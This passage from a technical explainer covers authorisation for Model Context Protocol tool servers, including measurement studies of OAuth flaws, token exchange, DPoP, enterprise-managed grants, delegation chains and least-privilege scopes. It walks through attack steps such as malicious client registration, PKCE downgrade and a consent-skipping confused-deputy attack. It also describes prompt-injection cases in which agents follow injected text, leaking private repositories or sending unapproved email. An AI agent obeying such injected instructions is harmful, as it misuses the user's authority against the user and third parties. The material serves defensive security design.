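| 26 March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1, with PKCE required and dynamic registration recommended |
| 18 June 2025 | Tool servers publish the address of their authorisation server, and clients must name the intended audience |
| 25 November 2025 | Client ID Metadata Documents recommended, and discovery through OpenID Connect, a sign-in standard built on OAuth, added |
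| 28 July 2026 | Clients must check the issuer when a response names one, client credentials are bound to their issuer, and dynamic registration is deprecated |

In the main example in the March 2025 revision of Model Context Protocol, the tool server also signed users in and issued its own tokens, though the protocol permitted a separate authorisation server. Under the June revision, tool servers were no longer responsible for either task, according to Parecki (2025), an OAuth specialist. A company could therefore use its existing sign-in system instead of building a new one into every tool server.

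Dynamic registration went from strongly recommended to deprecated in sixteen months. It still works, but Model Context Protocol (2026) confirms that a future version will remove it. The protocol's deprecation policy allows at least twelve months before removal.

Authorisation was optional in March 2025 and still is. Developers who support it must use OAuth 2.1, but others can publish tool servers that accept calls from anyone. Existing servers also don't change when the specification does. Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that servers built in the protocol's first year probably rely on assumptions that later revisions have dropped.

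### How live servers authenticate their callers

The largest measurement of these practices comes from Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet, and found 28,715 possible MCP servers. They then sent each one an MCP greeting and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. In a random check of 100 of these, only one turned out not to be an MCP server. The live servers divided as follows:

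| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

A static key identifies whoever holds it, but it provides no standard way for a user such as Dana to sign in and give consent. It may be adequate for a server with a single user.

Many of the open servers may pose little risk. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection and found that most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, mistakenly published without authentication. Anyone who could reach it could query more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses.

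*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that in July 2026, 91.8 per cent of 414 audited servers lacked OAuth. The comparable figure is 69.55 per cent, rather than the 40.55 per cent above, because servers with static keys also lack OAuth. The remaining gap is probably due to how each study found its servers. Padilla drew on eleven sources, including code-hosting sites and package registries, and 41.6 per cent of the servers confirmed in one round of measurement had disappeared three days later.

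### How Zhou and colleagues chose 119 servers

Zhou and colleagues next tested whether servers with OAuth had implemented it correctly. They could test only a small and unusual part of the 2,428. Manual registration with each server would have taken too long, so they kept the 1,118 that advertised dynamic registration. They then removed 999 of those:

- 387 were duplicates, such as several addresses for the same server.
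- 316 had strict company access controls.
- 207 failed to connect or to complete the process.
- 50 advertised dynamic registration but did not support it.
- 32 did not require authentication after all.
- 7 returned a response immediately, without any action by the user.

The remaining 119 are about 5 per cent of the OAuth servers and 1.5 per cent of all the live ones. The researchers connected to them using the agent in the code editor VS Code, while a program monitored the traffic for missing protections and sent altered requests to see whether the server would accept them. The program raised 379 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 325 of them by hand. They used their own accounts and stopped before taking over anyone else's.

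### Nine flaws and the bindings they lack

Every one of the 119 servers had at least one flaw. The study distinguishes nine types:

| Flaw | Missing binding | Servers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious dynamic registration | Callback address to a client whose identity someone has checked | 114 (95.8%) |
| PKCE downgrade | Code to the client that requested it | 81 (68.1%) |
| Consent page bypass | User's approval to the callback address | 72 (60.5%) |
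| Open redirect | Callback address in the request to the registered one | 28 (23.5%) |
| Blind client trust | Client ID to an actual registration | 12 (10.1%) |
| Layer inconsistency | Code to client during a further sign-in to a second service | 12 (10.1%) |
| Nested context pollution | Final callback address to the original request | 7 (5.9%) |
| Code replay | Code to a single exchange | 6 (5.0%) |
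| Weak state | Response to the request | 3 (2.5%) |

These counts add up to 335, ten more than the study's stated total of 325. The difference is too small to change the overall pattern.

Malicious dynamic registration exploits an authorisation server that lets anyone register a client anonymously with any callback address. One affected service gave coding agents access to error reports from live applications. An attacker could register a client, receive a genuine client ID and send a user a sign-in link. If the user approved, the server would send the authorisation code to the attacker's callback address, and the attacker could exchange it for a token. Seven of the study's nine entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities involved this flaw.

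A PKCE downgrade occurs when the authorisation server accepts a request with no challenge, or with the weak `plain` method. Even if the client uses PKCE correctly, an attacker can leave it out of a forged request. This flaw is most dangerous when combined with an open redirect. One server for workspace documents had both, so an attacker could change the callback address, receive the victim's code and exchange it without a verifier. Of the 28 servers with an open redirect, 15 accepted an entirely different domain, and the other 13 accepted smaller changes, such as a different path on the same site.

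The consent page flaw affected 72 servers, which did not show users the callback address. A user could then approve a request without realising that a different program on the same computer would receive the code. Zhou and colleagues recommend always showing the exact address, with a warning if it is local. They did not test whether users read such warnings. Dana might notice an unfamiliar website, but she probably wouldn't notice a different port number on her own machine.

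Blind client trust means that the authorisation server accepts an unregistered client ID. An attacker can use this to make the consent page display the name of a familiar application.

Layer inconsistency and nested context pollution can arise only when the tool server also signs the user in to a second service, as 81 of the 119 servers did. In layer inconsistency, the client's sign-in uses PKCE but the second sign-in does not. Nested context pollution involves the `state` value, where 40 servers stored routing information such as the client's callback address. Seven of them accepted an altered address. Servers can prevent this by storing the routing information themselves and sending only a random reference to it.

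Code replay means that an authorization code still works after the client has exchanged it, so someone who finds a used code can obtain another token. Weak state means that the `state` value is missing, fixed or predictable, so the client cannot match a response to its request.

### What the result covers

Every server in the sample had a flaw, but the sample included only servers that offer dynamic registration, so the finding does not extend to all OAuth servers or to MCP servers in general. The most common flaw was in dynamic registration itself, so the 1,310 OAuth servers that did not advertise it are very unlikely to have that flaw. The sample also excluded the 316 servers with strict company access controls, which may have been better protected in other ways.

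The near-universal rate also depends on what counts as a flaw. MCP had recommended dynamic registration so that unknown clients could connect without human involvement. A server that follows this advice will accept unfamiliar callback addresses unless its developer adds restrictions. An attacker still has to persuade a user to open a link and approve the request. The 114 cases are therefore better evidence of the mechanism's risks than of careless programming. Failing to enforce PKCE is harder to excuse, because MCP had required clients to use it since March 2025.

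Zhou and colleagues partly blame how quickly the specification changed. They suggest that many developers implemented just enough of OAuth to make connections work and left out the checks that make them safe. They recommend that authorisation servers restrict callback addresses and refuse every request without an S256 challenge. They also advise moving from dynamic registration to Client ID Metadata Documents, as MCP's maintainers did two months later.

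### Whether OAuth is enough

Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, argues that OAuth is a good fit for agents despite these results. He points out that the July 2026 changes introduced no fundamentally new concepts, because OAuth deployments have long had to identify issuers, distinguish types of client and bind credentials to the server that issued them. MCP connects more clients, servers and organisations, which makes mistakes more likely, but the remedy is to apply established practices consistently in all of them.

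The flaws found in the study largely support Tabata's argument. All have known remedies, and several are common outside MCP. Zhou and colleagues cite 2022 work by Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen, who found that 97 of 100 ordinary OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. PKCE downgrades succeeded against 43 per cent of the providers that supported PKCE. The rate among the MCP servers was higher, at 68.1 per cent, but the two samples are too different to compare closely.

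The same evidence shows that consistency is hard to achieve. Dhamsania recommends placing a gateway in front of a company's tool servers, so that one program checks every token the same way. A gateway can catch a token with the wrong audience even if a tool server's developer forgot to check. It cannot fix an authorisation server that ignores PKCE or hides the callback address, because those faults affect the sign-in before any token reaches the gateway. The shop would therefore do better to use an established authorisation server that enforces these checks than to write its own.

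Tabata's argument is strongest for the connection itself. If every binding holds, the shop knows that the token was issued for its tool server, with Dana's approval, to the client that asked for it. The bindings do not limit how the agent then uses the token.

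## Choosing whose identity a call carries from one service to the next

When the agent's client calls `issue_refund`, the tool server receives a token that lets it act on Dana's request. It then has to call the payment service, and Dana's token has the wrong audience for that. The shop's developer can handle the second call in four ways, which differ in what the payment service learns about the caller:

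| Arrangement | Whom the payment service sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Forward Dana's token | Dana, with no sign of the tool server | Callers can skip the tool server's checks |
| Use the shop's own account | The shop | Only the tool server can tell who asked for the refund |
| Impersonate Dana | Dana | An agent's refund looks like one Dana made herself |
| Exchange Dana's token for one that names both parties | Dana, and the software acting for her | The payment service must trust the issuer and understand the new token |

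### Forwarding Dana's token

Forwarding the token, known as token passthrough, takes the least work because the tool server only copies a header. But the payment service would have to accept a token meant for the tool server. Anyone holding that token, including the agent's client or a thief, could then call the payment service directly and skip the tool server's check of Dana's 200-dollar limit. Model Context Protocol lists rate limits, request validation and traffic monitoring among the controls that passthrough can bypass.

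Passthrough also makes the records misleading. The payment service would log the refund as coming from Dana's client, although the tool server sent the request, so an investigator would have trouble reconstructing what happened.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) forbids a tool server from passing the token it receives on to another service. To call that service, the tool server needs a separate token from the service's authorisation server. The rule applies even to a server that only relays requests, partly because its developer may want to add checks later.

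### The shop's own account and the confused deputy

The tool server can instead sign in to the payment service with an account that belongs to the shop. This is simple and MCP allows it, but the account must be able to make the largest refund any employee may request. Every call to the payment service uses the same account, so the tool server has to enforce each employee's permissions.

A tool server that makes that decision badly becomes a confused deputy. Suppose one of Dana's colleagues may look up orders but not refund them, and has a token with only the scope `orders:read`. The colleague's client calls `issue_refund`. The tool server confirms that the token is genuine and has the right audience, but its developer forgot to add a scope check. The server then requests the refund with the shop's account, and the payment service accepts because that account is allowed to make refunds, so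 the colleague has used the shop's authority without stealing a credential.

Model Context Protocol describes another version of the problem, which arises during sign-in. Suppose that the payment service asks each employee to approve the tool server on a consent page, and that it knows the tool server by one fixed client ID. The tool server, meanwhile, lets any agent's client register with it. An attacker can exploit this combination as follows:

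1. Dana connects through her usual agent and approves the tool server. The payment service stores a cookie in her browser to remember her consent.
2. The attacker registers a client with the tool server, gives a callback address under the attacker's control, and sends Dana a sign-in link for that client.
3. Dana opens the link. The payment service recognises the cookie and the tool server's client ID, so it skips the consent page.
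4. The tool server sends its own authorisation code to the attacker's callback address. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can now issue refunds as Dana.

The payment service cannot prevent this, because both sign-ins appear to come from the same client. The tool server has to ask Dana to approve the new client before it sends her browser to the payment service.

### Caller identity confusion

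A tool server can also fail to distinguish between callers after a successful sign-in. For instance, it might mark itself "authorised" when Dana connects, then accept calls from anyone. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, call this caller identity confusion. They examined 6,137 open-source MCP servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript and classed 2,846 (46.4 per cent) as insecure.

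Their program, MCPAuthChecker, works in three stages. It first finds the point in the code where a tool call starts to run. It then follows each path from there to a sensitive operation, such as running a command or contacting an outside service, and looks for an authorisation check on the way. If the code contains a check but its effect is unclear, the program runs the tool and sees whether the call succeeds without fresh authorisation. It sorts the insecure servers into three groups:

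| Authorisation | What the server does | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Runs the call without a check | 1,279 |
| Cached | Checks once, for example at start-up, and reuses the result | 242 |
| Inconsistent | Checks during calls, but relies on shared memory or partial checks | 1,639 |

These counts add up to more than 2,846, apparently because some servers have tools in more than one group.

The servers with cached authorisation included one for the workplace chat service Slack and one for Amazon's cloud billing data. Each signed in once with a powerful credential and used it for every later call. Anyone able to call the Slack server's tools could therefore read or post messages without a Slack credential. Popular projects were no safer, as only 23 of the 66 classified servers with more than 1,000 GitHub stars were secure.

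The 46.4 per cent figure may be too low, because the study's breakdown by category covers only about 5,400 servers. If the other 740 or so gave no usable result, about 53 per cent of those that did were insecure. The program also makes mistakes. In a manual check of 100 projects, its authorisation analysis caught about 92 per cent of the relevant cases in Python and 90 per cent in the other two languages, with false positive rates below 5 per cent.

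A larger uncertainty is how many of these servers an attacker could reach. An attacker must be able to send calls to a server that a legitimate user has already authorised. A local server that communicates over standard input and output normally takes calls only from the program that started it, so it may be hard to attack even if it doesn't check the caller. Huang and colleagues tested code on their own machines rather than on live services, so their figure measures how common the weakness is in published code, not the share of running servers that an outsider could exploit.

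Huang and colleagues recommend tying the caller's token and identity to a session at the start of each connection. MCP has since removed sessions from the protocol, so the shop's server should identify the caller from the token in each request. The server should never store a general record that someone has signed in.

### Why a handle is not a permission

A handle such as `refund_key` identifies a stored record, as an order number does, but having it shouldn't entitle anyone to use that record. Otherwise, anyone who obtained Dana's `refund_key` could complete her refund. The key could leak fairly easily because it passes through the model's input, where an injected instruction might make the model copy it into a call to another server.

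The Model Context Protocol forbids servers to treat possession of a handle as authentication. It recommends storing each record under both the user's ID and the handle, for example `dana:rk_8Vq2Lm`. When a call arrives, the server takes the user ID from the verified token and looks up the record under that ID and the handle. If a colleague sends Dana's handle, the server looks under the colleague's ID and finds nothing. The server must not take the user ID from the tool's arguments, because the model could fill in someone else's.

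Handles should also be random, so that nobody can guess them, and they should expire. These measures reduce the chance that a stranger gets a working handle, but the server still needs to check whose it is.

### Impersonation and delegation

If the shop wants its call to the payment service to show that the refund is for Dana, the tool server can trade her token for a new one. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines the method. The new token can represent either impersonation or delegation.

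With impersonation, the token names only Dana, and the payment service treats the tool server as if it were her. The authorisation server can still limit the token's scope and lifetime. Impersonation suits an older payment service that has limits for each employee but no way to represent an agent. But if fifty wrong refunds appear in the service's log, the shop cannot tell from that log which ones Dana made herself.

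With delegation, the token names Dana and the party acting for her. The example below assumes that the payment service accepts tokens from the shop's authorisation server. The tokens are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), signed records whose fields are called claims. Dana's original token contains these:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "sub": "dana",
  "aud": "https://tools.shop.example/mcp",
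  "client_id": "https://agent.example/oauth/client.json",
  "scope": "refunds:write",
  "exp": 1796432400,
  "may_act": { "sub": "https://tools.shop.example/mcp" }
}
```

The issuer (`iss`) is the shop's authorisation server, the subject (`sub`) is Dana, and the audience (`aud`) is the tool server. The expiry time (`exp`) is in seconds since the start of 1970. The `may_act` claim states who may act for Dana, in this case the tool server.

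The tool server sends this token to the authorisation server along with a token of its own:

```http
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: login.shop.example
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded
Authorization: Basic dG9vbHM6...

grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
&subject_token=eyJkYW5h...
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
&actor_token=eyJ0b29s...
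&actor_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
&resource=https://payments.example/api
&scope=refunds:create
```

The subject token represents Dana and the actor token represents the tool server. The `Authorization` header contains the tool server's own login. Jones and colleagues make this login a matter for each deployment, but they warn that without it anyone who stole Dana's token could trade it for others. The authorisation server validates both tokens, compares the tool server with `may_act`, applies the shop's policy and returns a token with these claims:

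```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "sub": "dana",
  "aud": "https://payments.example/api",
  "scope": "refunds:create",
  "exp": 1796429460,
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://tools.shop.example/mcp",
    "act": { "sub": "https://agent.example/oauth/client.json" }
  }
}
```

The token's subject is still Dana, but only the payment service should accept it, and it expires much sooner. The outer `act` claim identifies the tool server as the current actor, and the inner one records that the request reached the tool server through Example Agent.

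The payment service can use the outer claim, but not the inner one, to decide whether to allow the refund, because Jones and colleagues make earlier actors "informational only". The shop therefore could not rely on the payment service to enforce a lower maximum for refunds that began with an agent. It would have to apply that limit at the tool server, or at the authorisation server before the new token is issued.

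Token exchange adds a request to each refund, unless the tool server reuses the new token until it expires. Revoking Dana's token doesn't automatically cancel the new one, because the two aren't linked after the exchange. Having the new token expire after a minute or so limits the harm.

If the payment service accepts only the shop's account, the tool server could put Dana's name in a reference field. That would help with bookkeeping, but the payment service could not verify the name.

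### Tying a token to a key with DPoP

All the tokens so far are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an OAuth standard from 2023, ties a token to a cryptographic key so that a stolen copy is useless without the key. It works as follows:

1. The client creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one.
2. When it asks for a token, it sends the public key in a short message signed with the private key. The authorisation server puts a hash of the public key in the token.
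3. With every later request, the client sends the token and a newly signed message called a proof.
4. The tool server checks the signature on the proof, then confirms that the key matches the hash in the token.

The proof for Dana's refund might contain:

```json
{
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://tools.shop.example/mcp",
  "iat": 1796429400,
  "jti": "q81-Zt5w",
  "ath": "fUHyO2r2Z3DZ53EsNrWBb0xWXoaNy59IiKCAqksmQEo"
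}
```

These claims give the HTTP method, the address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the access token. A server that stores recent identifiers can reject a reused proof.

DPoP also hinders token passthrough. If the tool server forwarded Dana's token, it could not sign a proof for the payment service, because the private key is on Dana's computer. In a token exchange, the authorisation server can tie the new token to the tool server's own key.

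The proof doesn't cover the body of the request, so it doesn't protect the amount of the refund. It also doesn't distinguish between tools, because an MCP client sends its calls to one address with the same HTTP method. An attacker who controls the client can use the key without copying it. If a prompt injection leads the model to propose a refund, the genuine client signs a valid proof for it.

### Central approval through an identity provider

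Token exchange is straightforward when one authorisation server covers both services, but the parcel-tracking company has its own authorisation server. Under MCP's standard arrangement, each employee of the shop would have to approve the connection to the parcel server. The shop's security staff would have no central control over these approvals, and an employee could connect a personal account by mistake.

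Many companies already have an identity provider, a system through which employees sign in to all their work applications. The shop's authorisation server can play this part. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, propose that the identity provider should also decide which applications may call one another. The signed grant it issues for this purpose is known as ID-JAG. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes how an MCP client uses one:

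1. Dana signs in to the agent through the shop's identity provider. The client receives an ID token, a signed statement of who she is.
2. The client asks the identity provider to exchange the ID token for a grant addressed to the parcel company's authorisation server.
3. The identity provider checks the shop's policy, such as whether support staff may use the parcel server. If they may, it issues the ID-JAG.
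4. The client sends the ID-JAG to the parcel company's authorisation server, which checks its signature, issuer, audience and expiry time.
5. That server applies its own rules and issues an ordinary access token for the parcel company's tool server.

The ID-JAG might contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "sub": "dana",
  "aud": "https://login.parcels.example",
  "client_id": "example-agent-17",
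  "resource": "https://tools.parcels.example/mcp",
  "scope": "parcels:read",
  "jti": "5f0c92e1",
  "iat": 1796429400,
  "exp": 1796429700
}
```

The grant's audience is the parcel company's authorisation server, so the tool server should not accept the ID-JAG. The shop can refuse to issue the grant, and the parcel company can reject it or allow less access than requested. The grant identifies the client that will act for Dana, but it doesn't have to include an `act` claim.

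Dana never sees a consent page for the parcel server. That is reasonable for company data, since the shop is entitled to decide who may use it, but under Model Context Protocol individual consent is still the ideal for consumer applications. The convenience also brings a security risk. Approved servers connect when an employee first logs in, so Dana's agent may load tools she doesn't need, and each one adds text from another company to the model's input.

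MCP's extension for this arrangement became stable on 18 June 2026, according to mcp.directory's *MCP Enterprise-Managed Authorization, Explained (2026)*. Model Context Protocol reported that Okta was the only identity provider at launch and that the servers supporting the extension included Asana, Atlassian, Figma and Linear. Anthropic made it generally available to Claude's business customers on 24 August, according to Proser's *Enterprise-managed auth is GA and your MCP server needs a new grant type*.

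The ID-JAG format is less settled than the extension that depends on it. Parecki and colleagues' revision of 21 May 2026, the fourth since the working group's first, was a working draft of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises OAuth. Attesto Phoenix's *Identity Assertion grant (ID-JAG / MCP Enterprise-Managed Authorization)*, a software library's documentation, already refers to two later revisions. A company that adopts the format now should expect to update its software.

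### Chains of agents

Dana's agent may hand work to other agents. For example, a support agent might read her request and pass the refund to a specialist refund agent, which calls the tool server. The shop then has to know who passed authority to whom, and how much each agent received.

Nested `act` claims can provide the record. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a dedicated `delegation_chain` claim whose entries a recipient can verify cryptographically. The shop could then trace a wrong refund back through both agents to Dana. But the record doesn't reduce anyone's authority. If the support agent gives the refund agent a token for everything Dana may do, the record will only show that it did. To pass on less authority in ordinary OAuth, the support agent would have to ask the authorisation server for a narrower token.

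Other designs let the holder of a token narrow it without contacting the authorisation server. This is called attenuation. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, gives an example with three levels:

| Holder | Tools it may use | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating agent | All | 5 dollars |
| Research agent | Search and browse | 50 cents |
| Temporary sub-agent | Search | 10 cents |

Each agent adds a signed block to the token before passing it on. The block records the recipient, the reason for the delegation and the new limits. The service at the end checks every block and rejects the token if any agent tried to delegate more authority than it had. The first block sets the maximum number of delegations, which is three by default.

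In a test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP's checks added 2.35 milliseconds to a task that took 2.75 seconds, most of which was spent waiting for the model. AIP rejected all 600 simulated attacks, but these were six attacks repeated 100 times each. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six. It missed the other two because it doesn't limit handovers or require a stated reason, so the comparison partly measures whether ordinary tokens enforce AIP's own rules. Prakash has not yet compared AIP with a working OAuth system.

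OAuth's token exchange can record the original chain in nested `act` claims, although the authorisation server decides whether to include them. Prakash also argues that token exchange keeps no such record, which is too strong. The better argument for AIP is that an agent can reduce authority on its own.

Under AIP, the service checks the budget limit declared in the token but doesn't keep a running total, so other software has to add up what the agents spend. An attacker who captures a token can also reuse it until it expires. AIP's first version has no working system for revoking tokens, so it relies on lifetimes of under an hour.

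A limit on the arguments would suit Dana's refund better than a general budget. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes tokens that list the permitted tools and arguments. The support agent could give the refund agent a token for `issue_refund` on order 1042, up to 40 dollars. If the refund agent then read a malicious note, it could not use that token to refund 450 dollars. Niyikiza's design also ties each token to a key, so an eavesdropper could not reuse the token without the key.

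This works only if the support agent sets the right limits. If the note misled the support agent first, the agent could create a token for 200 dollars, the most Dana's authority allows. A token capped at 40 dollars might still permit several 40-dollar refunds, unless the server counts them or requires a single-use `refund_key`.

Attenuation predates AI agents, and two existing token formats, macaroons and Biscuit, already support it. AIP uses Biscuit for its chains. *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), another proposal submitted to the IETF, identifies a drawback in each format. Every service that checks a macaroon holds the secret needed to create one, and Biscuit uses a format from outside the IETF's standards. The proposal therefore adds attenuation to the token formats that OAuth already uses.

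### Agents with identities of their own

The exchanged token identifies Example Agent by the client ID that its vendor published. Every copy of the program has the same ID, so the ID doesn't show which copy handled Dana's request. Some agents also work without a user. If the shop ran an agent every night to compare refunds with bank records, having that agent sign in as Dana would be misleading.

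One approach treats an agent as a workload, a general term for running software. The platform that starts a workload gives it a short-lived credential, so nobody has to store a password in its files. Companies such as Uber and Netflix already use SPIFFE, a standard for such credentials. Prakash describes two IETF drafts from early 2026 that extend this approach to agents. One combines SPIFFE with OAuth and the work of WIMSE, the IETF's group on workload identity. The other ties an agent's identity to its owner's in a single credential, which covers two parties but not a longer chain.

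Agents differ from most workloads in at least two ways. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026) points out that software may create many agents on demand for a single user, while OAuth is designed for clients that register in advance and SPIFFE for identities that an administrator sets up individually. An agent can also be talked into misusing its credentials, and a workload identity shows only which program is running, not whether it is following its owner's wishes.

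Web Bot Auth, another IETF effort, addresses the separate problem of how a website can recognise an automated visitor. The agent's operator publishes a public key, and the agent signs its web requests with the matching private key. The parcel company's website could then tell a genuine Example Agent request from one sent by a program that had copied its name. The signature identifies the operator, not the user, so the website would still need other evidence that the agent was acting for Dana.

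In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. The paper asked for comments on how organisations could apply existing identity standards to agents, and did not set a new standard.

### Whether to extend OAuth or replace its assumptions

Many of these proposals build on OAuth, and specialists disagree about how much they can rely on it. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, thinks OAuth already has most of the necessary parts, including the `act` claim, but lacks a consistent way to use them. Different kinds of token represent the acting party differently, and no common label distinguishes an AI agent from an ordinary service. Ngiam, whose company sells MCP software, similarly says that the gap "isn't a failure of OAuth",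 which was designed for a direct relationship between a user and an application. On this view, ID-JAG is a good example of how to fill the gap because it combines two existing OAuth mechanisms.

Sweeney argues that existing standards fail agents in seven ways. OAuth assumes that a person gives consent in a browser, but agents act on their own and may exist only briefly. It also has no way to create an identity for a new agent from nothing, and no standard way to narrow authority when one agent passes work to another. No standard defines a portable record of which agent used whose credential, for what operation and through which chain.

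Sweeney's own solution is a profile of existing standards, so the dispute is about which of their assumptions can be kept. One is that clients register before they act, and another is that an authorisation server takes part whenever authority is passed on. Both hold for Dana's refund, which involves a known client, one tool server and one payment service, so token exchange is enough. They are harder to maintain if her agent creates temporary helpers that work across several companies. Getting a central server to approve every handover would be slow, and some of the companies might not trust the same server.

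The IETF has not yet settled on an answer. According to *Credential Delegation for AI Agents*, the IETF revised the OAuth working group's charter in June 2026 to cover agents that act for users, and several dozen individual drafts now address parts of the problem. A shop building its refund tool today would do better to use token exchange, which is already a standard, than to rely on a draft that may change or expire.

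## Granting only the permissions a task needs

Dana asked for one 40-dollar refund on order 1042, but the scope `refunds:write` permits refunds on any order. Her own 200-dollar limit restricts the agent somewhat, but still allows it to refund 199 dollars.

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap between the operators that OAuth scopes usually grant and the operations that users ask for. An operator is a tool, such as `issue_refund`, while an operation is the tool together with its arguments, such as a refund of 40 dollars on order 1042.

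There are at least six ways to bring the permission closer to the task. They differ in who sets the limit and in what goes wrong when a request is vague or someone has manipulated it:

| Method | Who sets the limit | Part played by a model | Vague request | Manipulated request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finer scopes | The service's developer, in advance | None | The client asks for a wide scope to be safe | Injected text can use everything the scope allows |
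| Step-up requests | The tool server, from the call it receives | Proposes the call | The client may request a scope the task doesn't need | An injected call leads to a consent page, which Dana may approve |
| Structured permission details | The client proposes them and Dana approves | May supply the values | Someone has to fill in the missing values | A false amount appears in the request |
| Permissions computed from a plan | A solver, and then Dana | Writes the plan | The plan contains unnecessary calls | An injected step adds permissions, which Dana may approve |
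| Scopes matched to the task's meaning | The authorisation server | Judges each scope | The model withholds a needed scope or allows a needless one | Outside text in the request can justify a wider scope |
| Limits derived from the user's sentence | Each service | Translates the sentence once | The service asks Dana about the call | Dana may sign an altered sentence |

### Finer scopes

The shop could replace `refunds:write` with two scopes, one for refunds up to 50 dollars and one for larger refunds. This takes little work, and ordinary software can enforce the limit.

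*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example of how much limiting permissions can help. A coding assistant connected to GitHub with an older kind of token can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. It needs only two read-only tools to summarise one repository's open issues. A malicious instruction in a public repository reportedly led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A token restricted to reading the public repository would have prevented this. But the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires permission to write.

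Sharma and colleagues argue that no set of scopes can be fine enough to match what each task needs. Amounts vary continuously, every extra argument multiplies the number of scopes, and some values are unknown until the task has started. For example, if a user asks to pay a quarter of a credit card balance, nobody can define a scope for that amount beforehand.

Fine-grained scopes also help only if clients request them. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) compared the permissions that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested with those their advertised actions required, and found six connectors that requested more than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested access to 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. Its permissions let it change and delete emails, although its interface offered only reading.

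Scope names may contribute to such mistakes. In Google Calendar, the scope for reading public events allows more methods than the scope for reading events in general, although the names suggest the opposite.

### Requesting more scopes as the task proceeds

A client can start with a few scopes and request others when a call needs them, which OAuth specialists call step-up authorisation. Under the Model Context Protocol, if the server's initial refusal doesn't list any scopes, the client requests all those in the server's metadata. Servers are supposed to limit that list to the minimum needed for basic use.

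Suppose Dana's client has a token with only `orders:read`, and the model proposes a refund. The tool server replies:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
  scope="refunds:write",
  resource_metadata="https://tools.shop.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp",
  error_description="Refunds need an additional permission"
```

The client then asks the authorisation server for a new token and repeats the call. The Model Context Protocol advises servers to list all the missing scopes in one reply, so that the user doesn't face several consent pages for one operation. The server may choose the scopes based on the call's arguments, so the shop could require a special scope only for refunds above 100 dollars.

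If the customer's note led the model to propose the refund, the server would send the same reply. Dana would see a request for refund permission when she had only asked to look up an order. She might notice the attack, but the page would show only a general permission for refunds, not the 450 dollars the agent was about to send.

Clients also accumulate permissions through step-up authorisation. The new token should include the scopes the client already had as well as the missing one, because otherwise the client could lose permissions that other operations need. The Agentic AI Foundation says this rule supports long tasks that need more privileges along the way. But it also keeps `refunds:write` in the client's later tokens after Dana's refund is complete.

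Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, measure this kind of exposure by counting the unneeded permissions available at each step. Suppose the agent looks up an order, issues a refund and then sends the customer a message, and that each step needs one permission:

| When the agent receives permissions | Unneeded at step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at the start | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
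| Each when first needed, then kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Each for one step only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Granting permissions on demand halves the total by removing permissions granted too early. It doesn't remove permissions the agent has finished using, which account for 3 of the total in both the first and second rows. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern across 12 simulated workflows. The average total was 26 when all the task's permissions were granted at the start and 13 when they were granted on demand, and finished permissions accounted for 13 in both cases.

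They also tested a small model, Qwen2 7B, on an email task. After sending an approved message, the agent received injected text with an instruction to send another to an outside address. The second message went out in all nine runs in which the agent kept its permission to send, and in none of the three runs in which that permission expired after one step. The test covered one workflow with one old model, and the researchers had specified which permission each step needed, which a real system would have to work out.

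Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose a system in which an agent has a small baseline of authority and borrows more for a limited time. Borrowing uses up a budget, and the system shows the agent's planner how much of it each permission it requests or keeps will use. When the time or budget runs out, the agent returns to the baseline. The proposal has no experimental results yet. The shop could achieve part of the effect by issuing tokens for `refunds:write` that last a few minutes and requiring a new approval after that.

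### Putting the amount and order in the permission

OAuth already has a way to describe a permission more precisely than a scope can. Rich Authorization Requests, defined in the standard RFC 9396, let a client send structured authorisation details, as *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) notes. For Dana's refund, the client could send:

```json
"authorization_details": [
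  {
    "type": "shop_refund",
    "locations": ["https://tools.shop.example/mcp"],
    "actions": ["create"],
    "order_id": "1042",
    "maximum_usd": 40
  }
]
```

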